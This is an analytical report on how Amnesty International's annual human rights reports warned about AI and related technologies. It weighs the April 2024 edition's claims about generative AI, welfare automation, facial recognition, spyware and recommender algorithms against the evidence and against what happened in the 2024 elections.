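# Amnesty International's warnings about AI in its annual State of the World's Human Rights reports

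## What are Amnesty's annual reports, and what did they say about AI before 2024?

Amnesty International is a human rights organisation with its head office in London and, by its own count, 10 million people in its movement. Members and individual donors provide most of its money. Nearly every year it publishes *The State of the World's Human Rights*, a country-by-country survey of what governments, armed groups and companies did to people's rights in the previous year, covering some 150 countries. In the April 2024 edition, Amnesty listed new technologies, including generative AI, among four global threats and forecast that these technologies would do harm in that year's elections. The opening chapters of earlier editions, from 2018 on, mentioned technology only in occasional sentences or paragraphs.

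### What the survey contains

Amnesty International said *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2024) was meant to document human rights concerns in 155 countries, connect them across regions, look ahead to their implications and call for action. Its intended readers were government leaders, policymakers, advocates and activists. The report is 418 pages long, according to Amnesty International UK's press release for the same edition, *UK 'deliberately destabilising' human rights globally*.

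The editions since April 2021 open with a preface of about four pages, signed by the secretary general, Agnès Callamard. The next chapter, the global analysis, identifies worldwide trends and makes demands of governments, usually in a block at the end of each part. It grew from four pages in April 2021 to seven in March 2023. Five regional overviews follow, and then the country entries, which fill most of the book. The preface is the only personal statement, as the other chapters have no bylines and Amnesty is responsible for them as an organisation.

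Amnesty's staff monitor each country through the year, and the global analysis adds up their findings. Amnesty International (2022), for instance, counted new laws restricting expression, association or assembly in at least 67 of 154 countries. Such counts draw on interviews, statistics from bodies like the World Health Organization, and Amnesty's own longer investigations, which the footnotes often cite.

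Amnesty International also uses video as evidence. For example, its *Annual Report 2021/22* (2022) covers the death of Kevin Agudelo, a young footballer shot at a vigil in Cali, Colombia, on 3 May 2021, during a national strike. Amnesty verified videos from the scene and used them to establish that heavily armed police had been near where Agudelo died and had fired 5.56 mm Tavor rifles.

Amnesty warns at the front of the report that a country without an entry may still have human rights violations, and that a long entry does not mean a worse record.

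### How a claim changes on its way out

Findings can become overstated on their way from researchers to the public. Amnesty International explained on its website that, for 2021, it had counted the countries with credible allegations that police used unnecessary or excessive force against protesters. The global analysis said Amnesty had "documented" such force in at least 85 of the 154 countries it monitored. The accompanying graphic read "55% of countries use excessive or unnecessary force against demonstrators". The arithmetic is right, but the graphic presents allegations as fact and applies the figure to countries in general rather than the 154 Amnesty monitored.

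The forecast was also firmer in the launch press release than in the April 2024 preface. Callamard wrote in the preface that technology-related violations were "likely to escalate" that year, while in the press release Amnesty International "forecasts that these problems will escalate".

The press release is separate from the survey, though most journalists start from it. National branches also rework it. Amnesty International UK put Britain's record first and added a warning about deepfakes (AI-made audio or video of real people) in the coming British election. Amnesty International's Nepal branch placed the release between the preface and the global analysis in a single booklet, so a reader could easily attribute a quote to the wrong text.

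### Names and dates

The reports' titles can be confusing because the second year is the year of publication. *Report 2022/23* came out in March 2023 and covers only 2022. The edition covering 2023 has two names, *Report 2023/24* and *The State of the World's Human Rights: April 2024*. Naming editions by month of publication avoids the confusion.

The series also has a gap for 2018 and 2019. For 2018, Amnesty published a 52-page booklet, *Rights Today*, which Amnesty International UK's *Women fight back* (2018) presented as the annual review. For 2019, Amnesty published separate regional reports.

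| Published | Year covered | Form | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 2017 | *Report 2017/18* | 159 countries |
| December 2018 | 2018 | *Rights Today* | Seven regions, in brief |
| 2020 | 2019 | Regional reports | Six regions, separately |
| April 2021 | 2020 | *Report 2020/21* | 149 countries |
| March 2022 | 2021 | *Report 2021/22* | 154 countries |
| March 2023 | 2022 | *Report 2022/23* | 156 countries |
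| April 2024 | 2023 | *Report 2023/24* | 155 countries |

### The technologies

Five technologies keep coming up in Amnesty's work, and not all of them are AI in any strict sense.

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video from a typed description, using patterns learned from a huge body of existing material. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, made it widely known. The output can look like a record of an event that never happened, which is a problem for anyone who relies on pictures as evidence.

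Facial recognition is an older technology. The software converts an image of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database and returns the closest matches. Police can run it on footage of a crowd to identify people who never gave their names. A false match can send police to the wrong person, but for someone at a banned protest, a correct match may be more dangerous.

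Spyware is software that someone secretly installs on a phone or computer to read its contents and track its user, and it doesn't need AI to do either. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Predator is another example.

Automated welfare systems take over part of a caseworker's job by combining official data about a household and deciding, or recommending, whether it qualifies for benefits. Some use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, while others apply rules that officials wrote. In the April 2024 edition of its report, Amnesty criticised a semi-automated system in Serbia.

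Recommender algorithms choose what each user of a social media platform sees, typically by ranking posts by how likely that user is to click, comment or keep watching. Amnesty ties them to what it calls the surveillance-based business model, in which platforms collect personal data, use it to keep people engaged and earn money from advertisers. By this argument, if anger keeps people engaged, the ranking will favour angry posts even though nobody at the company set out to spread them.

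When Amnesty warns about "technology", or a newspaper shortens that to "AI", the evidence may be about a hacked phone or a Facebook feed.

### Technology in the editions from 2018 to 2023

Amnesty International (2018), the February edition of that year, had no global analysis. Its foreword, by Salil Shetty, then secretary general, opened with the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, which had driven some 655,000 people into Bangladesh. Near the end, Shetty wrote that social media companies had responded weakly to abuse of women and incitement against minorities, and that a handful of companies held extreme control over what people saw online. Shetty also predicted that technology's ability to "blur the distinction between reality and fiction" would probably keep growing. Shetty did not mention AI, but the quoted phrase fairly describes what image generators could do five years later.

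Elsewhere in that edition, the coverage of digital technology was often about governments cutting off people's access to it. CADE's *Amnesty International releases 2017/2018 human rights report*, a digest of the internet issues, highlights Cameroon and Togo, which blocked the internet to stop journalists from working, and Afghanistan, where a new cybercrime law criminalised free expression.

Amnesty was meanwhile working on AI outside its annual reports. On 16 May 2018, it launched the Toronto Declaration with the digital rights group Access Now at the RightsCon conference. Access Now (2018) described the declaration as addressing the danger that machine learning systems will discriminate. The two organizations argued that governments and companies should judge such systems by existing human rights law. The following year, in *Surveillance Giants*, Amnesty argued that the business model of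 Google and Facebook, which depends on tracking people on a vast scale, itself threatens privacy and other rights.

The yearly review was slower to take this up. In December 2018, Amnesty International's *Rights Today* (2018) included a section on abuse of women on Twitter, which cited a poll in eight countries in which 23% of women had experienced online abuse or harassment. Amnesty accused Twitter of enforcing its rules against hateful conduct inconsistently and often not responding to reports of abuse, but did not mention algorithms.

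Covid-19 dominated the next full edition, published in April 2021. In the global analysis, Amnesty International (2021) noted in one sentence that some governments had bought digital surveillance equipment to target human rights defenders and journalists, and in another that some European governments were expanding their surveillance capabilities or threatening to. Callamard's preface mentioned the technology giants only for their pandemic profits.

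The March 2022 edition has more, including a paragraph on "Big Tech" in Callamard's preface that reads mostly as good news. The Pegasus Project, a joint investigation by journalists and human rights experts into NSO Group's spyware, had exposed state surveillance of government critics. A US court had let WhatsApp's case against NSO go ahead. Regulators had fined Amazon €746 million and WhatsApp €225 million over data protection.

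The global analysis in that edition was darker. Amnesty International reported that governments increasingly used facial recognition and other surveillance to identify people who led or joined protests, and that border technology often discriminated against people of colour. It also blamed "irresponsible social media companies" for feeding misinformation about vaccines. Of the full editions since 2018, this is the first to mention a recognisable form of AI in its opening chapters. The analysis discussed technology within each of its three themes (health and inequality, civic space, and refugees and migrants) rather than as a separate theme. Only one of its closing demands concerned technology: that social media companies act against false or misleading information.

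In the global analysis published in March 2023, Amnesty International (2023) stated that the algorithms and business practices of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had "substantially contributed" to grave violations against the Rohingya in 2017 by amplifying hostile content. This is the first substantial claim about an algorithm in the opening chapters of these editions. Shetty had begun with the same events in 2018, but the report that year treated the Rohingya and the power of the platforms as separate concerns. By 2023 Amnesty had investigated and was alleging a causal link.

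The report gives the Meta finding little prominence, though. It appears in a part of the chapter about armed conflict, in a paragraph that also covers companies that imported and distributed aviation fuel which Myanmar's military could use in air strikes. Technology has no heading of its own, and had none in 2021 or 2022 either. The chapter's introduction mentions "increasingly severe harms" from Big Tech's business model, but none of the demands that follow asks any government or company to do anything about them. Callamard gives technology one sentence in her preface, writing that people had turned it into a weapon to silence, disinform and prevent assembly.

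The launch press releases also focused on other issues. *State-sponsored hate spurs new era of social activism* (2018) led with hateful rhetoric from political leaders. Amnesty International led with the pandemic in April 2021, and Amnesty International (2022) with broken promises of a fair recovery from it. *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2023) began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the double standards of Western states. None of the four included technology in its headline points, but in April 2024 one of the three headline points was devoted to AI.

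### The Colombia images

A few weeks after the March 2023 edition came out, Amnesty was criticised for its own use of generative AI. To mark two years since Colombia's national strike, it had posted AI-generated pictures of the protests with captions urging police reform. According to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*, the pictures appeared on an Instagram account with over a million followers and on national Twitter accounts. A small notice in the bottom-left corner identified them as AI illustrations.

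Amnesty used the images to protect the protesters, many of whom had covered their faces to avoid identification. A spokesperson told VICE that the images allowed coverage "without endangering anyone who was present". Willison (2023), a blog post that relays this explanation, sides with the critics, who thought invented pictures of real abuses would damage Amnesty's credibility. The critics included human rights campaigners, who feared that such imagery could discredit human rights defenders generally.

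Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI-generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash* reported that Amnesty withdrew the pictures within days. Pontone (2023) wrote in *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* that Amnesty had apologised. The explanation quoted in Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash* was less apologetic. In it, Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's director for the Americas, said the criticism was distracting from support for the victims. A spokesperson defended the labels and pointed out that the images' vivid colours distinguished them from photographs.

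The safety argument had some merit, since Amnesty had reported only a year earlier that governments were using facial recognition on protesters. But blurring the faces in real photographs would also have helped protect them, and Amnesty had verified footage of armed police in Cali from the same national strike. Although the pictures were accurately labelled, they gave anyone who wanted to dismiss that footage an easy excuse.

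## What did the April 2024 report claim about AI, and on what evidence?

A year after the row over its Colombia pictures, Amnesty put generative AI in the opening paragraph of its annual report. Callamard began the preface with the film *Back to the Future* and described a world hurtling backwards on human rights while speeding into a future "overtaken by Big Tech and unregulated generative artificial intelligence". The rest of the edition covers technology at length, but very little of that coverage concerns generative AI.

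### Preface, press release and analysis

Callamard returned to technology near the end of the preface. She wrote that OpenAI had launched "ChatGPT-4" (ChatGPT running on its GPT-4 model) much earlier than expected and that, judging by the technology-related abuses of 2023, the prospects were "chilling indeed". She listed social media companies ignoring harmful content in wars, police use of facial recognition, surveillance at borders, and spyware. All the evidence she gave for this warning about generative AI came from older technologies.

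The headline point on AI in the launch press release (Amnesty International, 2024) was that the rapidly changing technology was creating "fertile ground for racism, discrimination and division" in an election year. Amnesty also warned that AI would probably accelerate the breakdown of the rule of law, a claim that appears in neither the preface nor the global analysis. Amnesty mainly used "breakdown" to mean states and armed groups flouting the laws of war in places such as Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar. To explain how technology contributed, it cited platforms that had stoked conflict and governments' use of spyware and automated tools, which depend little on the latest advances in AI.

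The global analysis is calmer in tone. It covers technology last, after civilians in armed conflict, the backlash against gender justice, and the effects of economic crises and climate change. It also mentions AI in the armed conflict section, in a passage on autonomous weapons. Amnesty acknowledged that generative AI, "like any new technology", may create opportunities, but said that without effective regulation it may also increase risks in welfare, education, employment, privacy and online safety.

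| Subject | Launch press release | Global analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare in Serbia | "Thousands of people" lost assistance | "Possibly thousands" did |
| Facebook in Ethiopia | Its algorithms contributed to ethnic violence | Meta's failure to curb incitement contributed to killings and other abuses |
| Pegasus spyware | Amnesty "uncovered" its use in four countries | Amnesty's research "helped uncover" it |
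| Generative AI | Has "transformed the scale of the threat" from existing technologies | "May also exacerbate risks" |
| The rule of law | AI will probably speed its breakdown | No such claim |
| The EU's AI Act | No mention | Agreed in 2023, but too weak |

In every row the press release is either bolder or less complete.

Amnesty never set out its argument as a chain of steps, but it amounts to this:

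1. Existing automated systems already harm marginalised people.
2. Generative AI makes those harms larger.
3. Regulation is not keeping up.
4. So the harm will grow.

### Welfare in Serbia

The clearest account of people harmed by automation concerns Serbia's Social Card registry, which a new law introduced in March 2022. The registry combines data on welfare applicants and recipients from several government databases. It flags households whose data don't match the eligibility criteria, and a social worker must then review the case urgently. The World Bank funded the registry as part of an €82.6 million loan.

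Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) draws on interviews with 21 recipients, all of whom had lost support since the law took effect, and on the files of five people who had appealed. Researchers also interviewed four social workers and eight government officials. The daughter of one interviewee, whom Amnesty calls Mirjana, died in February 2023. A human rights group paid 20,000 dinars (about €170) into Mirjana's account towards the funeral, the registry recorded the money as income, and she lost her benefits. She won on her second appeal, after months with no money from the state. A family of nine also lost its assistance because of two cars that the grandfather had sold for scrap years before.

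Social workers are supposed to make the decision, but interviewees said that social workers most often answered that the new system in Belgrade had decided and there was nothing they could do.

Others found similar cases. *Two years of the Social Card law*, by the A 11 Initiative, a Serbian campaign group that wants the law abolished, describes a waste collector whose recorded income implied selling 22 tons of cardboard in one month. *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out*, published in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's Context, reports on a single mother in Belgrade who had lost the benefits she relied on.

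The number of people who lost out because of the registry's errors is much less certain. The number of recipients fell by 35,000, or about a sixth, between March 2022 and August 2023. European Data Journalism Network's *Serbia, algorithmic discrimination rehearsals* (2022) had earlier put the number who had stopped receiving benefits at over 22,000. But people leave the welfare rolls for many reasons, and Amnesty acknowledged that it had no exact figure for denials due to the new system. The investigation used the phrase "possibly thousands", but the press release omitted "possibly".

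The interviews also can't show how often the registry gets a case wrong, or whether it errs more often than the paperwork it replaced, because Amnesty chose people who had lost support. Full documentation of the system could have helped to settle this, but the Serbian authorities declined to publish it. They had presented the registry as a neutral technical solution, and they rejected Amnesty's findings. The World Bank did not respond to Amnesty. According to RFE/RL, it promotes such registries as a "tool for inclusion".

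Amnesty put the Serbian case in a paragraph about "existing AI systems, among other technologies". The case may belong under "other technologies", since checking records against eligibility criteria takes no machine learning. The criteria were also harsh before anyone automated them, with an income threshold of 11,445 dinars (€97) a month, below the absolute poverty line. Amnesty's first recommendation to the government was to raise the payments.

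Amnesty International's *Digitally Divided* (2023) describes a Dutch case that would have been a better example of AI doing harm. The Netherlands used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and it gave higher risk scores to people with certain "racialized characteristics". Tens of thousands of parents and carers from low-income families lost essential support, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. But Amnesty had investigated the case in 2021, and the April 2024 edition covered 2023.

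### Facial recognition in New York and the West Bank

Facial recognition is AI by most definitions, though not generative AI. In the press release, Amnesty named Argentina, Brazil, India and the UK among the states increasingly using it to police protests and sporting events.

After Amnesty took legal action, the New York Police Department revealed in 2023 how it had used facial recognition to watch Black Lives Matter protests. Because this came from the police themselves, it is very strong evidence that the surveillance happened. It doesn't establish how the surveillance affected the protesters, and Amnesty gave no figures for identifications, arrests or mistakes in the global analysis.

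Amnesty published its research on the West Bank in 2023 as *Automated Apartheid*. In the global analysis, it claimed that Israel's use of facial recognition had reinforced restrictions on Palestinians' movement and helped maintain a system of apartheid. Researchers can check the restrictions on the ground, so a reader who shares Israel's rejection of apartheid as a legal judgement could still accept the finding about movement. In the press release, Amnesty also said that nowhere was the harmful use of facial recognition more pervasive, but it did not compare countries.

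### Facebook in Ethiopia

Amnesty released its research on Ethiopia in October 2023. In the global analysis, Amnesty discusses this research under armed conflict rather than technology, and says that Meta's failure to curb incitement on Facebook contributed to killings and other serious abuses of Tigrayans. In the press release, Amnesty names Facebook's algorithms as the cause.

The two versions are compatible, but only the one in the press release is about AI, because it concerns software recommending posts to more people. The other concerns a failure to remove posts, which could happen at a company that used no algorithm. Under either version, Meta's contribution is hard to measure in a war that, by Amnesty's account, led to as many as 600,000 civilian deaths. Amnesty had made much the same allegation about Meta and the Rohingya a year earlier, so by 2024 it was describing a pattern across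 two countries.

### Pegasus and the Predator Files

The technology chapter has a separate part on spyware. Amnesty's research helped uncover the use of Pegasus against journalists and civil society in Armenia, the Dominican Republic, India and Serbia. The Predator Files, a joint investigation by Amnesty and the media network European Investigative Collaborations, found that companies based in and regulated by the EU had freely sold spyware to states worldwide. Amnesty's regional overview for Asia and the Pacific added that agents of the Vietnamese state, or people acting for them, were probably behind an attempt to target dozens of social media accounts with Predator.

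The European Parliament responded in November 2023 with a resolution criticising the lack of action against abuses by the spyware industry. Amnesty's global analysis covers each of the cases above in only a sentence or two and mentions no reply from NSO Group, Meta or the Israeli authorities.

Together, the cases are good evidence that governments and companies already use technology in ways that harm people, but none of them involves generative AI.

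### What supports the claims about generative AI

Only one of the technology chapter's six footnotes (16 to 21) is attached to the passage on generative AI's risks. That footnote, note 16, cites Amnesty International's *Global: Companies must act now* (2023), an opinion piece that two Amnesty staff members, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, wrote for Al Jazeera. They were replying to a statement in which over 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Campbell and Kleinman thought it ironic that the people giving the warning were building the technology.

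Campbell and Kleinman's piece contains one example of harm from generative AI: early versions of ChatGPT had suggested that Indigenous women were "worth" less than other people. Its other examples are spyware and Facebook's role in Myanmar. The piece urged human rights organisations to "take the lead in identifying actual and potential harm" from generative AI. That is a fair request, but it means that much of the research was still to be done in June 2023.

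Note 17, which supports the sentence about existing AI systems, cites *Digitally Divided*, a primer on technology and inequality. The primer mentions generative AI in a passage on the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. Amnesty predicted that risks to job security would grow, and cited a news story about IBM's plan to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. None of the six notes cites *Trapped by Automation*, although it was the investigation behind the Serbian case.

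The global analysis cites *Silicon Shadows* (2023) in note 18 for its point about investors. Amnesty International's US branch produced that report with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The two organisations wrote to ten of the largest venture capital funds with investments in generative AI and to two start-up accelerators, asking how they checked for human rights risks. None replied. Using only public documents, the organisations found that one of the 12 stated that it checked for human rights issues before investing.

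But *Silicon Shadows* also has several pages of evidence, all from other people's research, on what generative AI had already done. These pages would have been a better source for the global analysis than the opinion piece. Freedom House, a US group that monitors political freedom, had found people using generative AI in at least 16 countries to "sow doubt, smear opponents, or influence public debate". Bloomberg had analysed more than 5,000 images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that pictures for higher-paying jobs tended to show people with lighter skin. Google's chatbot Bard had recommended conversion therapy for gay people. Amnesty International hedged some of this evidence with "allegedly".

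The remaining notes don't concern generative AI. Note 19 cites the Predator Files. Note 20 cites two reports on TikTok, whose recommender algorithm amplified depressive and suicidal content to young users, and note 21 concerns abuse of LGBTI people on X.

By April 2024, Amnesty could show that generative AI reproduced prejudice and that political actors were using it to mislead. It had not shown that generative AI made spyware, welfare systems or recommender algorithms more dangerous, although the press release claimed that the technology had "transformed the scale of the threat" from all three. The global analysis used the more cautious word "may", which fits the evidence much better.

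### Was AI "unregulated"?

Callamard called generative AI "unregulated" in the preface, and Amnesty said in the press release that regulation had "largely remained stagnant", but neither description fits the previous year very well.

The EU had gone furthest in regulating AI. Its negotiators agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, but it was not yet in force when Amnesty's report came out. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023), issued just after the agreement, noted that people considered the Act the most comprehensive AI law in the world so far. The Act would require high-risk systems, including those that can influence how people vote, to be assessed for their effect on fundamental rights. It would also let people complain about AI decisions that affected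 their rights and receive explanations.

Four months later, the press release did not mention the AI Act. Amnesty instead credited the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, with starting a global debate on AI regulation.

China had binding rules specifically for generative AI. These interim measures took effect in August 2023 and made providers of services to the public responsible for the content their systems produced. They also required that content to uphold "core socialist values", which gave a human rights organisation reason not to welcome them. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but a later president could revoke it.

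Amnesty's argument that the rules were bad was stronger than its argument that AI was unregulated. In June 2023, Amnesty International's *EU: AI Act at risk* called on the European Parliament to ban discriminatory profiling systems that target migrants and other marginalised groups. Amnesty International's *EU: AI Act must ban dangerous, AI-powered technologies* objected to a loophole, sought by technology companies, that would let them decide whether their own products counted as high-risk. The global analysis said the Act's final text did not go far enough and might help to expand and legitimise surveillance by police and migration authorities. A law that bans some uses and permits others with conditions can make the permitted ones easier to defend.

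Serbia's registry operated under a law written for it, and the companies that sold Predator were, in the words Amnesty quoted, "EU-based and regulated", yet people were harmed in both cases. The forecast that harm will grow therefore depends on what the rules require and whether anyone enforces them, as well as on how widely people use generative AI. Amnesty did not estimate any of these.

### What Amnesty demanded

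The global analysis ends with demands that governments immediately ban "highly invasive spyware" and facial recognition, take "robust legislative and regulatory steps" on the risks and harms of AI, and rein in Big Tech, particularly its surveillance-based business model.

Amnesty called for bans on the technologies for which it had documented cases, and for regulation of AI in general, where its evidence was thinner. That division is sensible, but the wording is loose. Amnesty didn't define "highly invasive" in the global analysis, and a literal ban on facial recognition would cover a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. *Digitally Divided* objects more narrowly to systems that identify people as a form of mass surveillance.

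Amnesty was more precise when it addressed specialists. Its recommendations on a draft Council of Europe text on AI, dated about two weeks before the annual report, cited calls for a moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist (Amnesty International, 2024). They also cited calls to stop remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no serious problems of accuracy or discrimination.

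The press release ends with a call for governments to take "robust legislative and regulatory steps" on AI and to act to rein in Big Tech. It omits the proposed bans and moratoriums, which were Amnesty's most specific demands, so journalists who relied on it alone would have missed them.

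## How was the 2024 warning reported, and did its election forecast come true?

Few people read a 418-page report, so news agencies largely decided what the public heard about the April 2024 edition. Their reporters had the same press release but reached very different conclusions about how much AI mattered.

### AI in the news of April 2024

Agence France-Presse (AFP) put AI in its first sentence. In a story carried by the Myanmar news site Mizzima (2024), AFP wrote that wars and the "rapid and unregulated rise" of AI threatened the post-war order. The Associated Press (AP) covered Gaza, Ukraine, China and women's rights first, and mentioned AI only in the last two paragraphs of the version in Newsday (2024). RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, mentioned it in one clause.

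Two other outlets gave technology more room. Common Dreams, a progressive American site, blamed "government aggression and the rise of Big Tech" in its first sentence. Notícias ao Minuto's *AI*, a Portuguese story, covered only the technology parts of the press release and left out Gaza and Ukraine altogether. (The "AI" in that headline probably stands for Amnistia Internacional.)

Voice of America (VOA), another US government broadcaster, strayed furthest from Amnesty International's wording. In its press release, Amnesty said the breakdown of the rule of law was "likely to accelerate" with advances in AI, and warned of a "supercharging" of violations if regulation kept lagging. The headline on Ridgwell's video report *Amnesty*, "Global Rule of Law on Brink of Collapse, Fueled by Artificial Intelligence", presented AI as already causing the breakdown.

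VOA opened its written story with the same claim and attributed it to the annual report, although Amnesty had made it only in the press release. Later in the story, Callamard gave VOA a different explanation, saying that violations of international law had increased "largely because of the increasing number of armed conflicts".

| Outlet | Where AI appears | What the story says about it |
|---|---|---|
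| Mizzima (AFP) | First sentence, and again under the subheading "AI threat" | Threatens the post-war order |
| Newsday (AP) | Last two paragraphs | "Could be deployed to stoke conflict" |
| VOA | First sentence | The breakdown "is being accelerated" |
| RFE/RL | One clause in the second paragraph | "Likely to exacerbate the situation" |
| Notícias ao Minuto | Throughout | The rule of law could collapse without effective rules |
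| Common Dreams | Well down the story, after Gaza | Makes it easier to target vulnerable groups |

AFP made a less visible change by naming "the rise of AI" as what was "enabling pervasive erosions of rights". In the preface, Callamard had written this about "tech", and her examples all came from older technologies, some of which use no AI.

AP erred in the other direction, presenting documented harm as a possibility. It reported that AI and mass surveillance tools "could" stoke conflict and encroach on rights, but Amnesty held that platforms had already stoked conflict and that governments were already using surveillance tools against people.

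Neither AFP nor AP mentioned any of the cases behind the warning. Common Dreams reported the use of facial recognition in New York and the West Bank, while Notícias ao Minuto mentioned the West Bank and the Serbian welfare system. Headlines also varied, and The Jakarta Post ran AFP's reporting under one that left out AI, *Post-WWII order on 'brink of collapse'* (2024).

### Trump, predators and a press conference in Dakar

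A year later, coverage of Amnesty's report focused on Donald Trump. The National's *Trump effect is catastrophe for billions, Amnesty International says* (2025) listed dissent, armed conflict, climate change and the rights of vulnerable groups as the report's main subjects. AFP's story, which Arab News published as *Human rights attacks accelerated by Trump second term* (2025), didn't mention AI until the second-to-last paragraph, which cited an "urgent need" for governments to regulate it. Amnesty had asked governments to do more about AI, but the "urgent need" in its global analysis was for regulation of technology in general.

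Amnesty International gave reporters little reason to lead on AI that year. In the headline points of its April 2025 press release, its only reference to technology was "tech transformations", in a list with inequality and climate collapse.

In April 2026 the report's theme was predatory leaders. Amnesty International UK's *UK accused of complicity as world faces most dangerous moment* (2026) opened by describing a new era of "predatory" power. JURIST's *Amnesty International's annual report warns global human rights under severe attack* quoted at length from passages on "predators" and the governments that appeased them, but did not mention AI.

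AI still received some coverage of its own. *Amnesty International report* (Faye, 2026), published on the Senegalese site Seneweb after a press conference in Dakar, covered only the AI part of the same edition. It discussed data centres, weak regulation and digital identity systems, and quoted a passage on workers in Africa who moderate content and label data. That passage may explain some of the local interest.

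### What Amnesty forecast

Amnesty International forecast that recommender algorithms would help spread hate and disinformation around the 2024 elections, and that generative AI would make this worse. In the global analysis, it called an increase in political misinformation and disinformation "likely", and an "especially grave risk" with so many elections due.

The mechanism is Amnesty's argument about angry posts, applied to campaigning. A politician attacks a minority to win votes, the ranking shows the post to more people, and the larger audience rewards the politician, who posts more of the same. Callamard called this an "endless and dangerous feedback loop".

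Generative AI can produce false images, audio and video in seconds, and it can help a campaign aim different messages at different groups. Callamard added that electoral regulation had not caught up.

Amnesty's press release gave two countries as examples. In the United States, it cited online harassment of LGBTI people and threatening anti-abortion content. In India, where about a billion people could vote, it cited attacks on peaceful protesters, discrimination against religious minorities and the use of spyware against journalists. None of these examples involves generative AI, and spyware does not depend on a recommender algorithm either.

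Amnesty's technology chapter did not mention a better example from the year the edition covered. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote.

It is also hard to tell whether the forecast came true. Amnesty did not say how much disinformation there already was, how to measure it or how much it would rise. Many later reviews examined whether AI changed who won, but Amnesty had not predicted that it would.

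In the April 2025 preface, Callamard wrote that 64 elections had taken place and that they "did not result in a victory lap for anti-human rights forces". Even if true, that describes the results and doesn't count against the forecast, since voters can reject a hateful campaign that reached all of them. She did not mention AI in the preface.

### Did the platforms spread hate and disinformation?

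Amnesty's most detailed evidence on this point concerns riots in Britain. On 29 July 2024, an attacker killed three young girls in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or an asylum seeker spread widely online, and mobs then targeted mosques, refugee shelters and Asian, Black and Muslim communities. The April 2026 global analysis in Amnesty International's *Annual Report* describes X as a "hotspot" for racist and Islamophobic rhetoric at the time.

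In its full analysis, published in August 2025, Amnesty examined ranking code that X had made public in 2023. It found that the code favoured posts likely to start conversations, and it found no step for assessing whether a post might cause harm.

This fits the feedback loop well. But public code shows only what a system rewards in principle, and X may have been running something different by the summer of 2024. The code can't show how many people saw the false claims because of the ranking, rather than because they were looking for news of the attack. X had also cut its trust and safety staff, so weak moderation is another possible cause.

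Britain had voted on 4 July, more than three weeks before the attack, so the riots are not evidence about an election. They do support what Amnesty said about algorithms and hate.

For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X in the run-up to the 2024 US election and reordered their feeds with a browser extension. Some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party improved by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and worsened by about as much in the second, a small shift, though the experiment lasted only ten days.

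Guess and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier experiment in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* During the 2020 US election, they worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation. On Facebook, users with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Amnesty treated hate and disinformation as content that algorithms spread together, but in this case the ranking seems to have increased the first and reduced the second.

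In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a surge of support on TikTok. Romanian intelligence documents described coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoting him. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, and the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok later that month, partly over its recommender system.

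Romania's election shows how much a recommender algorithm might matter, because coordinated accounts have little effect unless the platform shows their posts to other people. It is unknown how many votes this won for Georgescu, who also drew on real anger at the established parties. The court's ruling referred to the use of AI in the campaign, but the intelligence documents were mainly about social media accounts, influencers and money.

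In April 2025 Amnesty returned to the US elections, one of the two examples it had given. It wrote that they had highlighted Big Tech's "immense power" over the use and regulation of technology, and its ability to facilitate violations of the rights of migrants and LGBTI people. Amnesty gave no figures for hateful or false posts during the campaign, so we can't tell from this claim whether such posts had increased.

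The first part of the forecast holds up fairly well. Platforms carried hate and falsehoods to large audiences in 2024, and experimental evidence suggests that how platforms rank posts affects how people feel about their political opponents. It is much less clear whether the problem was worse than in earlier election years.

### Did generative AI make it worse?

The second part was less accurate. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they examined what the AI was used for and how much it would have cost to make similar content without AI.

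Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not identify and punish them. Amnesty had given much the same reason for its Colombia pictures. The other half did involve deception, but they judged that people could have produced similar material cheaply without AI, for example through ordinary editing or a false caption. They thought the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

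The study's sample is weak because WIRED's database contains only what journalists noticed, and successful fakes may have gone unnoticed. The cost argument is also stronger for a single video than for thousands of slightly different messages, which were part of Callamard's concern.

Meta's own figures support this. In December 2024 it reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections, including those in India and the United States. But Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, outsiders could not check it, and fact-checkers review only a small part of what people post.

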